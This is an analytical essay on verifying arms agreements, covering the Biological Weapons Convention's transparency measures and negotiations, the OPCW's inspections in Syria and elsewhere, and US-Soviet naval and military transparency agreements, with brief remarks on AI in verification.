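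Fewer than half the parties filed a return in any year before 2021. Participation then rose to 106 returns in 2023 and 113 in 2024. By 9 December 2025 the year's total had reached 117, about 62% of the parties and the sixth annual record in a row. Some of the states that don't file may have little to hide but too few staff to prepare a return. Bhutan told the other parties in 2025 that the main obstacle was a lack of resources, not a lack of political will, and other delegations agreed. The parties also disagree about whether the 1986 conference's description of the measures as "politically binding" requires them to file or only invites them to.

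Every party can read every return, but the public can read only those that the filing state agrees to release, according to *CBM statistics* (2024) from UNODA, the UN disarmament office. Excluding duplicate versions, only 31 of the 104 returns for 2023 were public, from about one party in six, according to *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024) by Shearer, Potter and colleagues. Public access matters because no official body analyses the data. Governments have to do it themselves, and it is unclear how many do. Researchers outside government could take over some of the work if they had the returns.

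Shearer and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security studied how to make the system more useful. Between May 2023 and January 2024 they held 37 interviews with 53 people from 24 countries. Of these people, 38 worked on or with national delegations and 15 were independent experts. The team sorted the responses under 73 headings, prioritized subjects that came up in at least ten interviews, and compared the concerns of officials with those of independent experts. They judge that the measures have not meaningfully increased confidence in compliance. Low participation, doubts about whether returns are complete and accurate, a lack of analysis, and restricted access have limited their value. But the team also drew from the interviews concrete ways to make the system more useful and less of a burden on governments.

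The interviewees, who included the chair of the current negotiations, knew the subject well, but they were self-selected. The researchers had approached more than 160 people and offices in 87 countries, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in CBMs than those who did not. The interviews can show what experts think would help, but not whether a return has ever changed one government's view of another. The researchers say they did not judge whether their interviewees were right.

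The historical record suggests a more basic limit, which is that states can leave secret work out of their returns. The Soviet Union filed returns from the start without disclosing the secret programme it was running. Russia's 1992 return did admit to an offensive programme, but Yeltsin had already done so, and American and British officials thought the account incomplete. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported on secret biodefence projects that the United States had not declared. The US government considered the projects defensive and legal, but concealing such work makes other states suspicious.

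In the 2025 talks the parties largely accepted that confidence-building measures can promote compliance but cannot be used to assess it. Filling in the forms also requires a government to find out which laboratories it has, and requires ministries that rarely speak to each other to share information. The system is hard to improve because asking for more detail would make each return more useful but would probably reduce the number of returns, and simpler forms would have the opposite effect.

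### The Trilateral Process

In the early 1990s, Washington, London and Moscow tried site visits, a much more intrusive measure. Pasechnik had given the two Western governments specific places to ask about, and in January 1991 a joint American and British team visited four Biopreparat sites. Soviet inspectors visited American sites that December. In September 1992, after Yeltsin's admissions, the three governments issued a joint statement that turned these visits into a programme, now known as the Trilateral Process.

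Each side could visit the other's non-military biological sites at any time, take samples, interview staff and make recordings, provided it respected commercial secrets. Visits to military sites would follow once the three had agreed on rules for them. Russia also reported that it had halved the staff of its military biological programmes. On paper, this political statement gave a stronger right of access than any the full membership of the convention has ever discussed adopting, though it was not a treaty.

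American and British teams visited Russian civilian sites in late 1993 and early 1994. Russian teams then visited sites in the United States and Britain, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer, one of which the US government had built to make biological weapons during the Second World War. David Kelly, a British inspector who took part, described the difficulties in his 2002 article *The Trilateral Agreement: lessons for biological weapons verification*. The Russian hosts disputed what the visitors could see and record, and their explanations of some equipment did not convince the visitors. The Russians claimed to have found signs of weapons work in America, and the United States rejected the claim. The three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military sites, and by about 1996 the process had stopped. Russia's main military biological institutes have stayed closed to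 foreign inspectors.

The Western visitors left the Biopreparat sites in 1991 convinced that the work there had gone well beyond defence, because Pasechnik had told their governments what to look for and they could compare his account with the buildings. But those governments could not make Russia open its remaining sites. The three countries had no neutral body to rule on disputes and no agreed penalty for refusing access. Reciprocity, which was meant to make the arrangement fair, let Russia answer each awkward question with one of its own. The defence ministry may have had ordinary military secrets to protect as well as illegal ones, and outsiders could not tell the two motives apart.

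### The verification protocol and its rejection in 2001

While the three powers were visiting each other's laboratories, the full membership was considering verification for all members. The 1991 review conference asked a group of government experts to examine the technical options. Their study, known as VEREX, identified 21 possible measures, some carried out on site and others from a distance. The experts reported in September 1993 that some of these measures would make the convention more effective, but that no single one would be enough. According to CBW Events, nobody has examined the technical side as thoroughly since.

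In 1994 the parties set up an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding protocol. By the spring of 2001 its chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare biodefence programmes, vaccine plants, high-security laboratories and certain other facilities. A new organisation would have visited randomly chosen declared sites to check the declarations' accuracy. It would also have helped states clear up questions about each other's declarations, and it could have investigated suspected violations, including at undeclared sites. Many of the declarations covered the same subjects as the CBM forms. This is what the stepping-stone hypothesis would predict, since the protocol would have turned a voluntary report into a legal duty, with visits to check it.

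The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text on 25 July 2001. He said that it would not improve the ability of the United States to verify compliance, would do little to deter countries that wanted biological weapons, and would put at risk national security information from biodefence work and the trade secrets of American companies. The US government also feared that it would weaken export controls. Mahley added that redrafting could not solve these problems because the whole approach was wrong. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the protocol as he described it failed both requirements, because it had too little chance of catching a cheat and exposed too much about honest states.

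The protocol's defenders included most European governments. Graham Pearson and Malcolm Dando of the University of Bradford and Nicholas Sims of the London School of Economics called the rejection a huge mistake. The defenders mainly argued that Washington should have compared the protocol with the existing convention, not with perfect verification. Mandatory declarations would give intelligence agencies something to check, and a state that left out a laboratory would risk being caught, which it does not risk now. On secrecy, they replied that the host could restrict what visitors saw, and that chemical companies had already accepted inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. They also noted that the United States had helped to weaken the measures it now called too weak, for example by resisting wide declarations of biodefence work.

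Both sides could cite experience. UN inspectors had compared Iraq's declarations with its foreign suppliers' records and forced it to admit in July 1995 that it had run an offensive biological programme. But the Security Council had imposed those inspections on a defeated country, with powers far beyond anything in the protocol. The Trilateral Process gave more support to the American view, since a determined host had frustrated visitors who had wide rights on paper. It also suggests that visits work best when they follow up good intelligence, which the protocol's investigations would have allowed. The protocol's defenders had the stronger argument on deterrence, because a cheating state has to consider the chance of exposure even when exposure is far from certain. Their case was weaker on secrecy. Nobody had tested whether routine visits to large numbers of drug companies would give away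 valuable information, and the American industry, made wary by Pfizer's experience, did not want to risk it.

The other states could have finished the text without the United States, and some delegates wanted to, but the group worked by consensus and stopped. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, which led the review conference to adjourn for a year. As alternatives, the United States offered national criminal laws, codes of conduct for scientists and better procedures for investigating outbreaks. The substitute hypothesis fits better here, since the main opponent of binding verification was also promoting softer measures. For the next two decades the parties met regularly to exchange views but had no mandate to negotiate.

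### The Working Group of 2023 to 2026

The 2022 review conference broke this deadlock by creating a Working Group to strengthen the convention. It gave the group seven topics, including transparency and verification, and 15 days of substantive meetings a year for four years. It also asked for two new bodies, one to advise on scientific developments and one to organise cooperation under Article X. The group had to decide by consensus.

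The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, drafted text based on the discussions during 2025. His October version, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), would set up another working group, open to every party, to develop "concrete compliance and verification measures, including possible legally-binding measures". The draft would not itself create any verification. The new group would meet for a proposed 20 days a year and consider on-site and off-site methods, mandatory declarations, and ways to investigate alleged violations. It would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032. The draft also called for training in how to complete CBM returns, a review of the forms every five years, and an increase in the support unit's staff from four to seven.

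Meyer's draft recommended extra voluntary measures, such as peer review, as a source of lessons, and encouraged states to hold practice visits with industry. It also stated that CBMs "can complement but should not substitute for verification", which addresses some parties' long-standing suspicion that voluntary transparency distracts from verification. Other parties think voluntary transparency is the way to find out what verification would involve.

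The group was supposed to finish by the end of 2025 but was still far from done. A plan for a special conference to approve the two new bodies early had collapsed in December 2024, when Russia objected that the plan did not fit the group's mandate. In December 2025 the delegates spent a week on a 29-page draft and had only just begun page 21 by the end. About half of the text was agreed. Iran repeatedly proposed amendments that no other delegation supported. Russia spoke more than any other delegation, and CBW Events could not tell whether it was trying to improve the text or to use up the time.

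The annual meeting of the parties followed immediately and lasted one day instead of three. The parties failed to agree on the rules of procedure or programme of work, as the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records. Russia had objected for the third year running to how observers would take part.

These tactics explain much of the delay, but there were also real disagreements, and not only with Russia and Iran. The hardest was about Article X and whether importing countries can challenge a refusal to export. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes this issue as deeply contested in the August 2026 session. On verification, some states think only legally binding measures can be effective, while others want to combine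 binding and voluntary ones. The United States wanted verification to focus on Articles I and II, which cover the ban and the destruction of stocks. Many others wanted a broader scope, and some would include the duty to cooperate under Article X. In December 2025, the United States also refused to endorse Chinese-backed guidelines for scientists that it had supported in 2022.

Russia's position shows how demanding a binding agreement can hinder more modest steps. Russia has long favoured a binding protocol and argued against measures that might distract from one. Now that the draft puts verification back on the agenda, Russia's procedural objections have delayed the body that would discuss it. CBW Events remarks that it would be odd for states that once refused other measures for lack of verification to block progress now that verification is on offer. A government can avoid both transparency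 and verification by insisting on verification, the more ambitious of the two, and then delaying it.

The negotiations moved faster in 2026. Delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on about 75% of the text by the end of the February session. By the end of August they had agreed on 93.5%, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), including the whole section on CBMs and nearly all the paragraphs on what the verification talks would cover. These percentages overstate the progress because they measure length, and the short passages that remained included the hardest disputes. All agreement was provisional, so a state that rejected the final package would not be bound by the paragraphs it had accepted.

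### The American proposal for AI-assisted verification

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would help to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The offer was striking because the United States had rejected the protocol. In December a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, came to Geneva for an event about the proposal, but many details remained unresolved. The United States has not accepted that verification must be "legally binding", and it raised questions about that phrase again in August 2026.

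Nobody has the staff to read and compare the returns, but AI could help by checking them against satellite images and against scientific papers and company records in many languages. If it found contradictions that human analysts miss, it would raise the chance of detecting violations without sending anyone into a laboratory, and so ease the trade-off between transparency and security. It would have less data on the 70 or so countries that file no return. An unusual pattern would also not show what a laboratory was for, which determines whether it is legal under the general purpose criterion, so someone would still have to visit.

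Trust is the other difficulty. CBW Events asks whether governments would accept a system whose conclusions nobody could fully explain, and whether secret intelligence used in its training might leak. A state accused on the basis of an American system's findings would probably call the system biased. A shared system might avoid that objection, but the parties would first have to agree on who ran it and which data it used. Some delegations were already uneasy in 2025 about using "open sources" in verification at all.

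### The session of December 2026

The Working Group's tenth and last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI could greatly increase the threat from biological weapons (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat*, 2026). He said the convention lacks a permanent body to assess new science, a dedicated mechanism for cooperation, and any way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The draft would establish the first two but provides only for more talks on verification.

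Even a successful session would leave the final decision to the review conference of 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that without an agreement the whole process risked "imploding", because governments would not repeat four years of work. Some delegates have begun to talk privately about moving part of the effort to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. Scientific advice and investigations of alleged attacks could be organised under the protocol, which has no equivalent of Article X for states to argue about. But it does not forbid states to develop or stockpile the weapons, so it offers no basis for checking the laboratories where a secret programme would begin.

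## The Chemical Weapons Convention: a ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. Unlike the biological treaty, it has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The convention has 193 parties. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. By July 2023 the parties had destroyed all their declared stockpiles under international supervision. But Syria, a party to the convention, had hidden part of its arsenal and continued to gas its own population.

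### A definition by purpose and three lists

Like the biological treaty, the convention uses a general purpose criterion. Any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, protection against chemical attack and domestic law enforcement.

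Inspectors cannot see intentions, so the negotiators added three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must report and where inspectors go. The schedules rank chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. The ban also covers chemicals outside the schedules. Chlorine is on none of them, but it becomes a chemical weapon if someone puts it in a bomb. The inspection figures in the table come from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

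| Category | What it covers | Industry inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Known weapons and close relatives, with little or no peaceful use | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Dangerous chemicals with some commercial uses | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals with a weapons history that industry makes in bulk | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | Plants making large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals | 130 |

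A state may hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined. It must report any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year, and inspectors may visit if the plant makes more than 200 tonnes. Most inspections go to plants that make no scheduled chemicals, because a flexible modern plant might be able to switch to making them.

### Declarations and routine inspections

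A state that joins the convention must declare any chemical weapons and the plants that made them, then destroy both at its own expense while inspectors watch. It must also report every year on its chemical industry. Each party sets up a national authority to collect this information from companies and send it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague.

Inspectors then compare the declarations with what they find. At an industrial plant, they tour the buildings, check production records and look for equipment that does not fit the declared work. They may also take samples. The host gets 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and five days' notice for a Schedule 3 plant or one that makes unlisted chemicals. Several thousand plants are liable to inspection, so many wait years for a visit. Routine inspections make it risky to misuse a declared plant, but they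 do not cover undeclared ones.

### Managed access and challenge inspection

The convention eases the trade-off between transparency and security through managed access, rules that let the host hide what inspectors do not need to see. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can let inspectors choose a certain number of rooms at random instead of opening all of them. It can also restrict chemical analysis to whether a listed substance is present, which protects the recipe for a company's product. The host must still make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden items have nothing to do with weapons. A separate confidentiality policy governs how the information is handled afterwards. The OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) calls the policy essential because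 the inspections are so intrusive.

A challenge inspection is meant to deal with undeclared sites. Any party can demand one anywhere on another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an abusive request within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. It must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of its arrival, and inspectors can then check vehicles leaving. But the state can take up to 108 hours after the team's arrival to let it inside, while the two sides argue about access.

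No party is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the convention's 29 years, and the OPCW's March 2026 account of its work mentions none. Parties have probably held back for several reasons. The accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and a host with four days to clean up might leave nothing to find, which would look like proof of innocence. The accused could also demand an inspection in return. The United States weakened the principle of challenge inspections with its 1998 implementing law, which lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. The law also forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis.

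### Why the chemical industry supported the treaty

The American Chemical Manufacturers Association backed a ban during the negotiations and helped to work out the inspection rules. Its members had a reputation to protect, since Iraq had built its chemical arsenal in the 1980s with Western equipment and materials. Companies also expected to be regulated and preferred rules they had helped to write. In 1989 industry representatives from many countries met government officials in Canberra and endorsed a treaty. Before negotiators settled the rules, firms let officials rehearse inspections in working plants to learn how much a visit would reveal.

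Chemical companies also had a commercial reason to support the convention. Parties may not sell Schedule 2 chemicals to states outside it, a restriction that took full effect in 2000. The association estimated that American companies could lose $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved ratification by 74 votes to 26, five days before the treaty took effect. Drug companies had no comparable incentive to support the biological protocol of 2001.

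The chemical industry gained confidentiality rules, reporting thresholds that exempt small users, and shared obligations for its foreign competitors. It has no vote in the OPCW, but the convention reserves some Council seats in each region for the states with the most important chemical industries. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five security agreements, also identifies the help that members receive with peaceful chemistry as an incentive to join.

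Governments also practiced disclosure and inspection before the treaty. In 1987 the Soviet Union showed foreign delegations its chemical munitions at a military site on the Volga, and in 1989 it agreed with the United States to exchange data on their stockpiles and visit each other's facilities. Britain ran practice challenge inspections at its own military bases. This is some of the best evidence for the stepping-stone hypothesis, but the end of the Cold War made both the practice and the treaty easier, and may explain much of why one followed the other.

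### Destroyed stockpiles and inspected plants

The parties destroyed 72,304 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, according to Ouvry, a French maker of protective equipment. Russia finished destroying its stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes in 2017, and the United States destroyed its last declared munition in July 2023. Both missed the final deadline of April 2012, but the other parties tolerated the delay because the two countries kept reporting their progress and inspectors could see the work going on.

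The total leaves out weapons that armies abandoned abroad. Japan left many in China during the Second World War, and by the end of January 2026 it had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 items declared so far, according to the OPCW.

The organisation completed its 3,000th industrial inspection in August 2015, when more than 80 states had plants open to inspection (Diplomat Magazine, *The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) today*, 2015). The total must now be well above 4,000. Inspectors carried out 200 industrial inspections in 39 states in 2025 and planned 210 for 2026, but the Director-General warned in March that travel costs and poor security might prevent them from completing the programme.

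The OPCW has not publicly reported finding a weapons programme through a routine industrial inspection. This may be because the inspections deter misuse, or because governments that want to cheat do so elsewhere, as Syria did.

### Syria after 2013

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States was threatening air strikes, and it negotiated a plan with Russia for President Bashar al-Assad's government to give up its chemical weapons. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria declared. Ships took the declared chemicals out of the country in 2014, and other states destroyed them. The plan removed a large arsenal during a civil war, but the government had kept some of its weapons, and its forces began to drop chlorine.

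The parties responded by creating new investigative bodies. A Fact-Finding Mission, set up in 2014, could determine whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them. A joint UN and OPCW team began naming those responsible in 2016, but its work ended after Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017. In June 2018 the parties voted 82 to 24 to give the OPCW its own Investigation and Identification Team. The team's first report, in April 2020, found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. Syria and Russia denied that government forces had used such weapons.

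The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the full membership suspended its voting rights and its right to sit on the Council or hold office. The Associated Press noted in Newsday that the organisation had never before imposed this penalty on a member. Assad lost little from the suspension. The Security Council could have imposed sanctions, but Russia and China vetoed a resolution to do so in 2017. The United States launched missile strikes in April 2017, and joint strikes with Britain and France a year later, but these governments were acting outside the convention.

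The theory that rivals need both detection and punishment to keep an agreement fits this case well. Inspectors noticed gaps in Syria's declaration from 2014 onwards and eventually listed 26 unresolved issues. The government could expect exposure but kept cheating because the consequences were bearable.

### Syria since the change of government

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities let the inspectors back in. The original declaration had covered 26 locations, but the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) estimates that more than 100 others may have been involved. In January 2026 the authorities handed over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages of documents. In May, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were the same type as those fired at Ghouta, according to UN Geneva (2026).

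Syria's cooperation with inspectors did not always keep items under control. Former officials had told inspectors of 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and the OPCW asked the authorities to keep them there. When the team arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone, reportedly to a scrapyard. Syria opened an investigation.

Syria amended its declaration in June, and the Council restored its rights by consensus in July, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. The 2021 decision had required Syria to meet all the Council's demands first, and 19 of the 26 issues were still open. But in November 2025 the parties had allowed the Council to take account of progress. That was sensible, because the penalty now fell on a government whose help the inspectors needed. However, the parties dropped a condition they had set in writing, although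 they limited the exception to Syria.

In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the newly found bombs. The new OPCW head, Sabrina Dallafior, said this was the first verified destruction of declared weapons in Syria since 2014 (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). On 26 November, Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, according to the state news agency (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

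Inspectors had complained for 12 years that the declaration was incomplete, and the finds confirm it. They also show how much a determined government can hide from inspectors who have a legal right to be in the country. Libya joined the convention in 2004 but also kept a hidden stock, which its new authorities declared only after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011.

### Nerve agents and the limits of attribution

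In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after contact with the same poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived a poisoning with another Novichok agent, and Western governments blamed the Russian state for that attack too. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks.

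Britain and Germany asked the OPCW for technical help, and its laboratories confirmed the use of nerve agents, but the organization had no mandate to name a culprit. In November 2019 the parties added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first change ever made to the schedules. Russia proposed some of the new entries. The additions took effect in June 2020, but they did not cover the particular agent used on Navalny two months later. That attack was still illegal because the convention bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, whether or not they are listed.

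The same principle came up in February 2026, when five European governments concluded that a toxin originally found in frogs had killed Navalny, who died in a Russian prison in 2024. The Director-General replied that the convention covers any toxic chemical used to kill, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory.

Finding a legal category for the 2020 poisoning was easier than getting Russia to explain it. In October 2021, 45 states used the convention's consultation clause to ask Russia about the poisoning, and Russia responded with questions of its own, much as it had during the Trilateral Process on biological sites. No government went further and demanded a challenge inspection. Russia did suffer a diplomatic setback in 2023, when it lost its seat on the Executive Council.

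The war in Ukraine has exposed another gap, because the OPCW's attribution team has a mandate only for Syria. The United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, and each side accuses the other of using them. At Ukraine's request, the OPCW made three visits and confirmed the presence of CS, a riot control agent that is allowed for policing but banned as a method of warfare. The Director-General said in March 2026 that identifying perpetrators outside Syria would need a new decision by the member states. He also said that the secretariat could not act on its own initiative over allegations in Sudan.

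Members can at least make such decisions by a two-thirds vote, which is how they created the attribution team and suspended Syria. In the biological weapons talks, which require consensus, a single opponent could have blocked both. According to China Daily (2025), a senior Chinese diplomat complained in November 2025 that votes were displacing the OPCW's tradition of consensus. The majority can vote to act against a violator, but it cannot make the violator's allies help.

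### The convention as a model for biology and AI

Wasil and colleagues draw lessons for AI from the convention and conclude that any serious agreement will need strong verification. They argue that the OPCW's authority to conduct challenge inspections has played a crucial part in its effectiveness. That authority may have deterred some cheating, but nobody has used it, so the evidence is thin. The supervised destruction of declared stockpiles is much stronger evidence for the value of inspectors.

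Inspectors also had advantages that other technologies may not offer. An army needs many tonnes of a chemical weapon, so the rules can ignore small users and concentrate on large plants, which are hard to move. The convention has done worst against assassins, who need very little. Biology is closer to the assassin's case because a small sample can multiply, and copying an AI model leaves no factory for inspectors to find. Chemical companies also had an established association that could negotiate for them and organise trial inspections.

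Chemical weapons had already lost much of their appeal. The US Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, 12 years before the convention took effect. Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. By that measure, the ban was shallower for the United States than the tonnage destroyed suggests. Governments have no similar wish to dispose of their most advanced AI.

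Defenders of the analogy can answer some of this. Training the largest AI models takes many specialised chips in large data centres, which inspectors could count. Wasil and colleagues suggest that chips could alert an international authority to unauthorised code, which might reduce the need to let foreigners examine a company's software. They also expect states to accept more intrusion if those states see more danger. For biology, supporters of inspection can again point out that chemical companies accepted visits. These are good reasons to borrow particular methods, such as trial inspections and tests that reveal only whether a banned item is present, but the methods would not create the willingness to disarm that existed before chemical inspections began.

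AI is also changing the OPCW's work. The Director-General set up a working group in December 2024. By March 2026 it had published a report, which was still awaiting formal adoption. The report covers automated and remotely operated laboratories, software that predicts the properties of molecules, the reliability of data, and AI governance. The organisation has also introduced an AI-supported platform that scans research, patents and news for technologies that might help its inspectors. In *Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, campaigners Kiyaei and Roul (2025) called on member states to act on the threat of AI misuse before it develops further. If someone used AI to design a new poison, the general purpose criterion would already ban it as a weapon, but states would not have to declare it as a scheduled chemical until they had added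 it to the schedules.

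## Military transparency between Washington and Moscow, 1972 to 2026

Alongside their arms treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union made a series of agreements to warn each other and to let each other observe their military activities. The first, in June 1963, set up the hotline, a direct teletype link between the two governments. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, messages between the two leaders had taken hours to encode, deliver and translate. They first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that the aircraft leaving nearby American carriers were only going to help the ship.

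The hotline still exists, with newer equipment. Both governments accepted it easily because it exposes no military secrets, but it could do little to help two captains whose ships were about to collide.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s the Soviet navy began following American fleets across the world's oceans. Soviet crews aimed weapons at American ships, fired flares, shone searchlights and cut across their paths, while American jets flew low over Soviet vessels. Elmo Zumwalt, who later headed the US Navy, called it "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken". On 10 May 1967 a Soviet destroyer collided with the USS *Walker* in the Sea of Japan, and a different Soviet destroyer collided with it the next day. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, wanted the government to consider letting the navy open fire in such cases.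 In April 1968 the Johnson administration proposed talks instead.

Moscow did not accept until November 1970. The historian David Winkler considers several possible reasons for accepting in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). A Soviet officer told an American delegate that his navy had put men in their early thirties in command of its new missile ships and worried that they lacked maturity. The growing Soviet merchant fleet was vulnerable to harassment. An agreement would also oblige the US Navy to treat a weaker rival as an equal.

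The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Richard Nixon's summit with Leonid Brezhnev. Pedrozo (2012) sets out its rules in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. Ships must keep clear of each other, stay out of the other side's formations and avoid hindering ships launching aircraft or refuelling. A ship watching another must stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights at their bridges, and pilots may not perform aerobatics above ships. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side also gives notice, normally three to five days ahead, of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to merchant ships.

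The navies handle complaints themselves. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008) instructs commanders to report a possible violation promptly and to follow up within 15 working days with a timeline, charts and, if possible, video. The U.S. Navy can then raise the matter with the Russian naval attaché. These exchanges "are not diplomatic protests", so neither government has to defend itself in public. Delegations review the evidence yearly. Captains can also signal their intentions to each other with an agreed code of flags, lights and radio messages.

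The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement largely avoids the trade-off between transparency and security. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler 2016) recounts that before the first review, in 1973, the head of the American delegation told his staff to "take no interest whatsoever in any kinds of secrets". The agreement covers submarines only on the surface, which keeps their underwater positions secret but does nothing to prevent underwater collisions. Secrecy did affect one rule. Moscow wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, but Washington refused, partly because its intelligence officers wanted to get close.

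The data on the results are poor. Pedrozo, citing a retired American admiral, reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Winkler also finds a substantial drop over the first decade. But the Vietnam War was winding down in the same period, and the definition of an incident varies with who is counting.

Accounts of particular practices that stopped after a complaint are better evidence. In 1983 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, told reporters that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. Most of this testimony comes from American officers and officials who took part, but Lehman served in an administration deeply hostile to Moscow and had little reason to flatter the Soviets.

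The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement covers only the seas beyond territorial waters. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in a part of the Black Sea that the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial waters. The two governments then agreed on a common interpretation of the law on passage through such waters. In 1989 they also signed a separate agreement on dangerous military activities, which covers accidental border crossings and hazardous use of lasers.

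Relations at sea worsened after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low over the USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic in April 2016, and a U.S. Naval Institute article describes a Russian fighter coming within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft in 2017. War on the Rocks' *Crowded Skies and Turbulent Seas* counts about 2,900 incidents between NATO and Russian forces from 2013 to 2020, with the three-year average rising by more than 60%. About 85% were aerial interceptions, many of them routine, so the total is a better measure of how often the forces met than of how often they broke the rules.

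The U.S. and Russian navies kept meeting under the Incidents at Sea agreement (INCSEA). They reaffirmed it at Naples in June 2016 (Stars and Stripes 2016) and met in Moscow in May 2021, after missing a year because of Covid-19 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021). But in March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea, and the drone's operators had to bring it down in the water. The agreement had worked well against reckless captains when their government wanted them to behave, but it has no penalty for a government that wants to intimidate.

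### The Stockholm and Vienna Documents

The main fear on land was that an army might use an exercise as cover for an attack. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 asked for notice of large manoeuvres but let the host decide whether to invite observers. The Stockholm Document of 1986 made both notice and observation firm political commitments, and the Vienna Documents later tightened them.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 1999 |
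|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Exercises that require notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Exercises that require invitations to observers | None | 17,000 troops | 13,000 troops |
| Inspections each state must accept | None | Three a year | Three a year, plus visits to check data |

The inspections were the major change. The *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986), agreed by the 35 members of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, allowed a state that doubted another's compliance to name an area to inspect. The host had to reply within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36. The inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both. The host could dispute the reasons for an inspection but could not delay it while doing so.

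Host countries also had some protection. They did not have to accept more than one inspection a year from the same country, and they could close military installations, ships, vehicles and other sensitive points to inspectors. But they could not close whole exercise grounds, because inspectors had to be able to see whether a large force was assembling, which did not require looking inside its tanks.

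Moscow had long treated inspection as espionage. When the Stockholm talks opened in January 1984, the Soviet bloc wanted declarations, such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, while NATO wanted advance notice, observers and inspections. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985, hoped to make the Soviet Union safer through politics rather than by preparing for an unlikely war. He also needed better relations with the West to carry out his domestic reforms.

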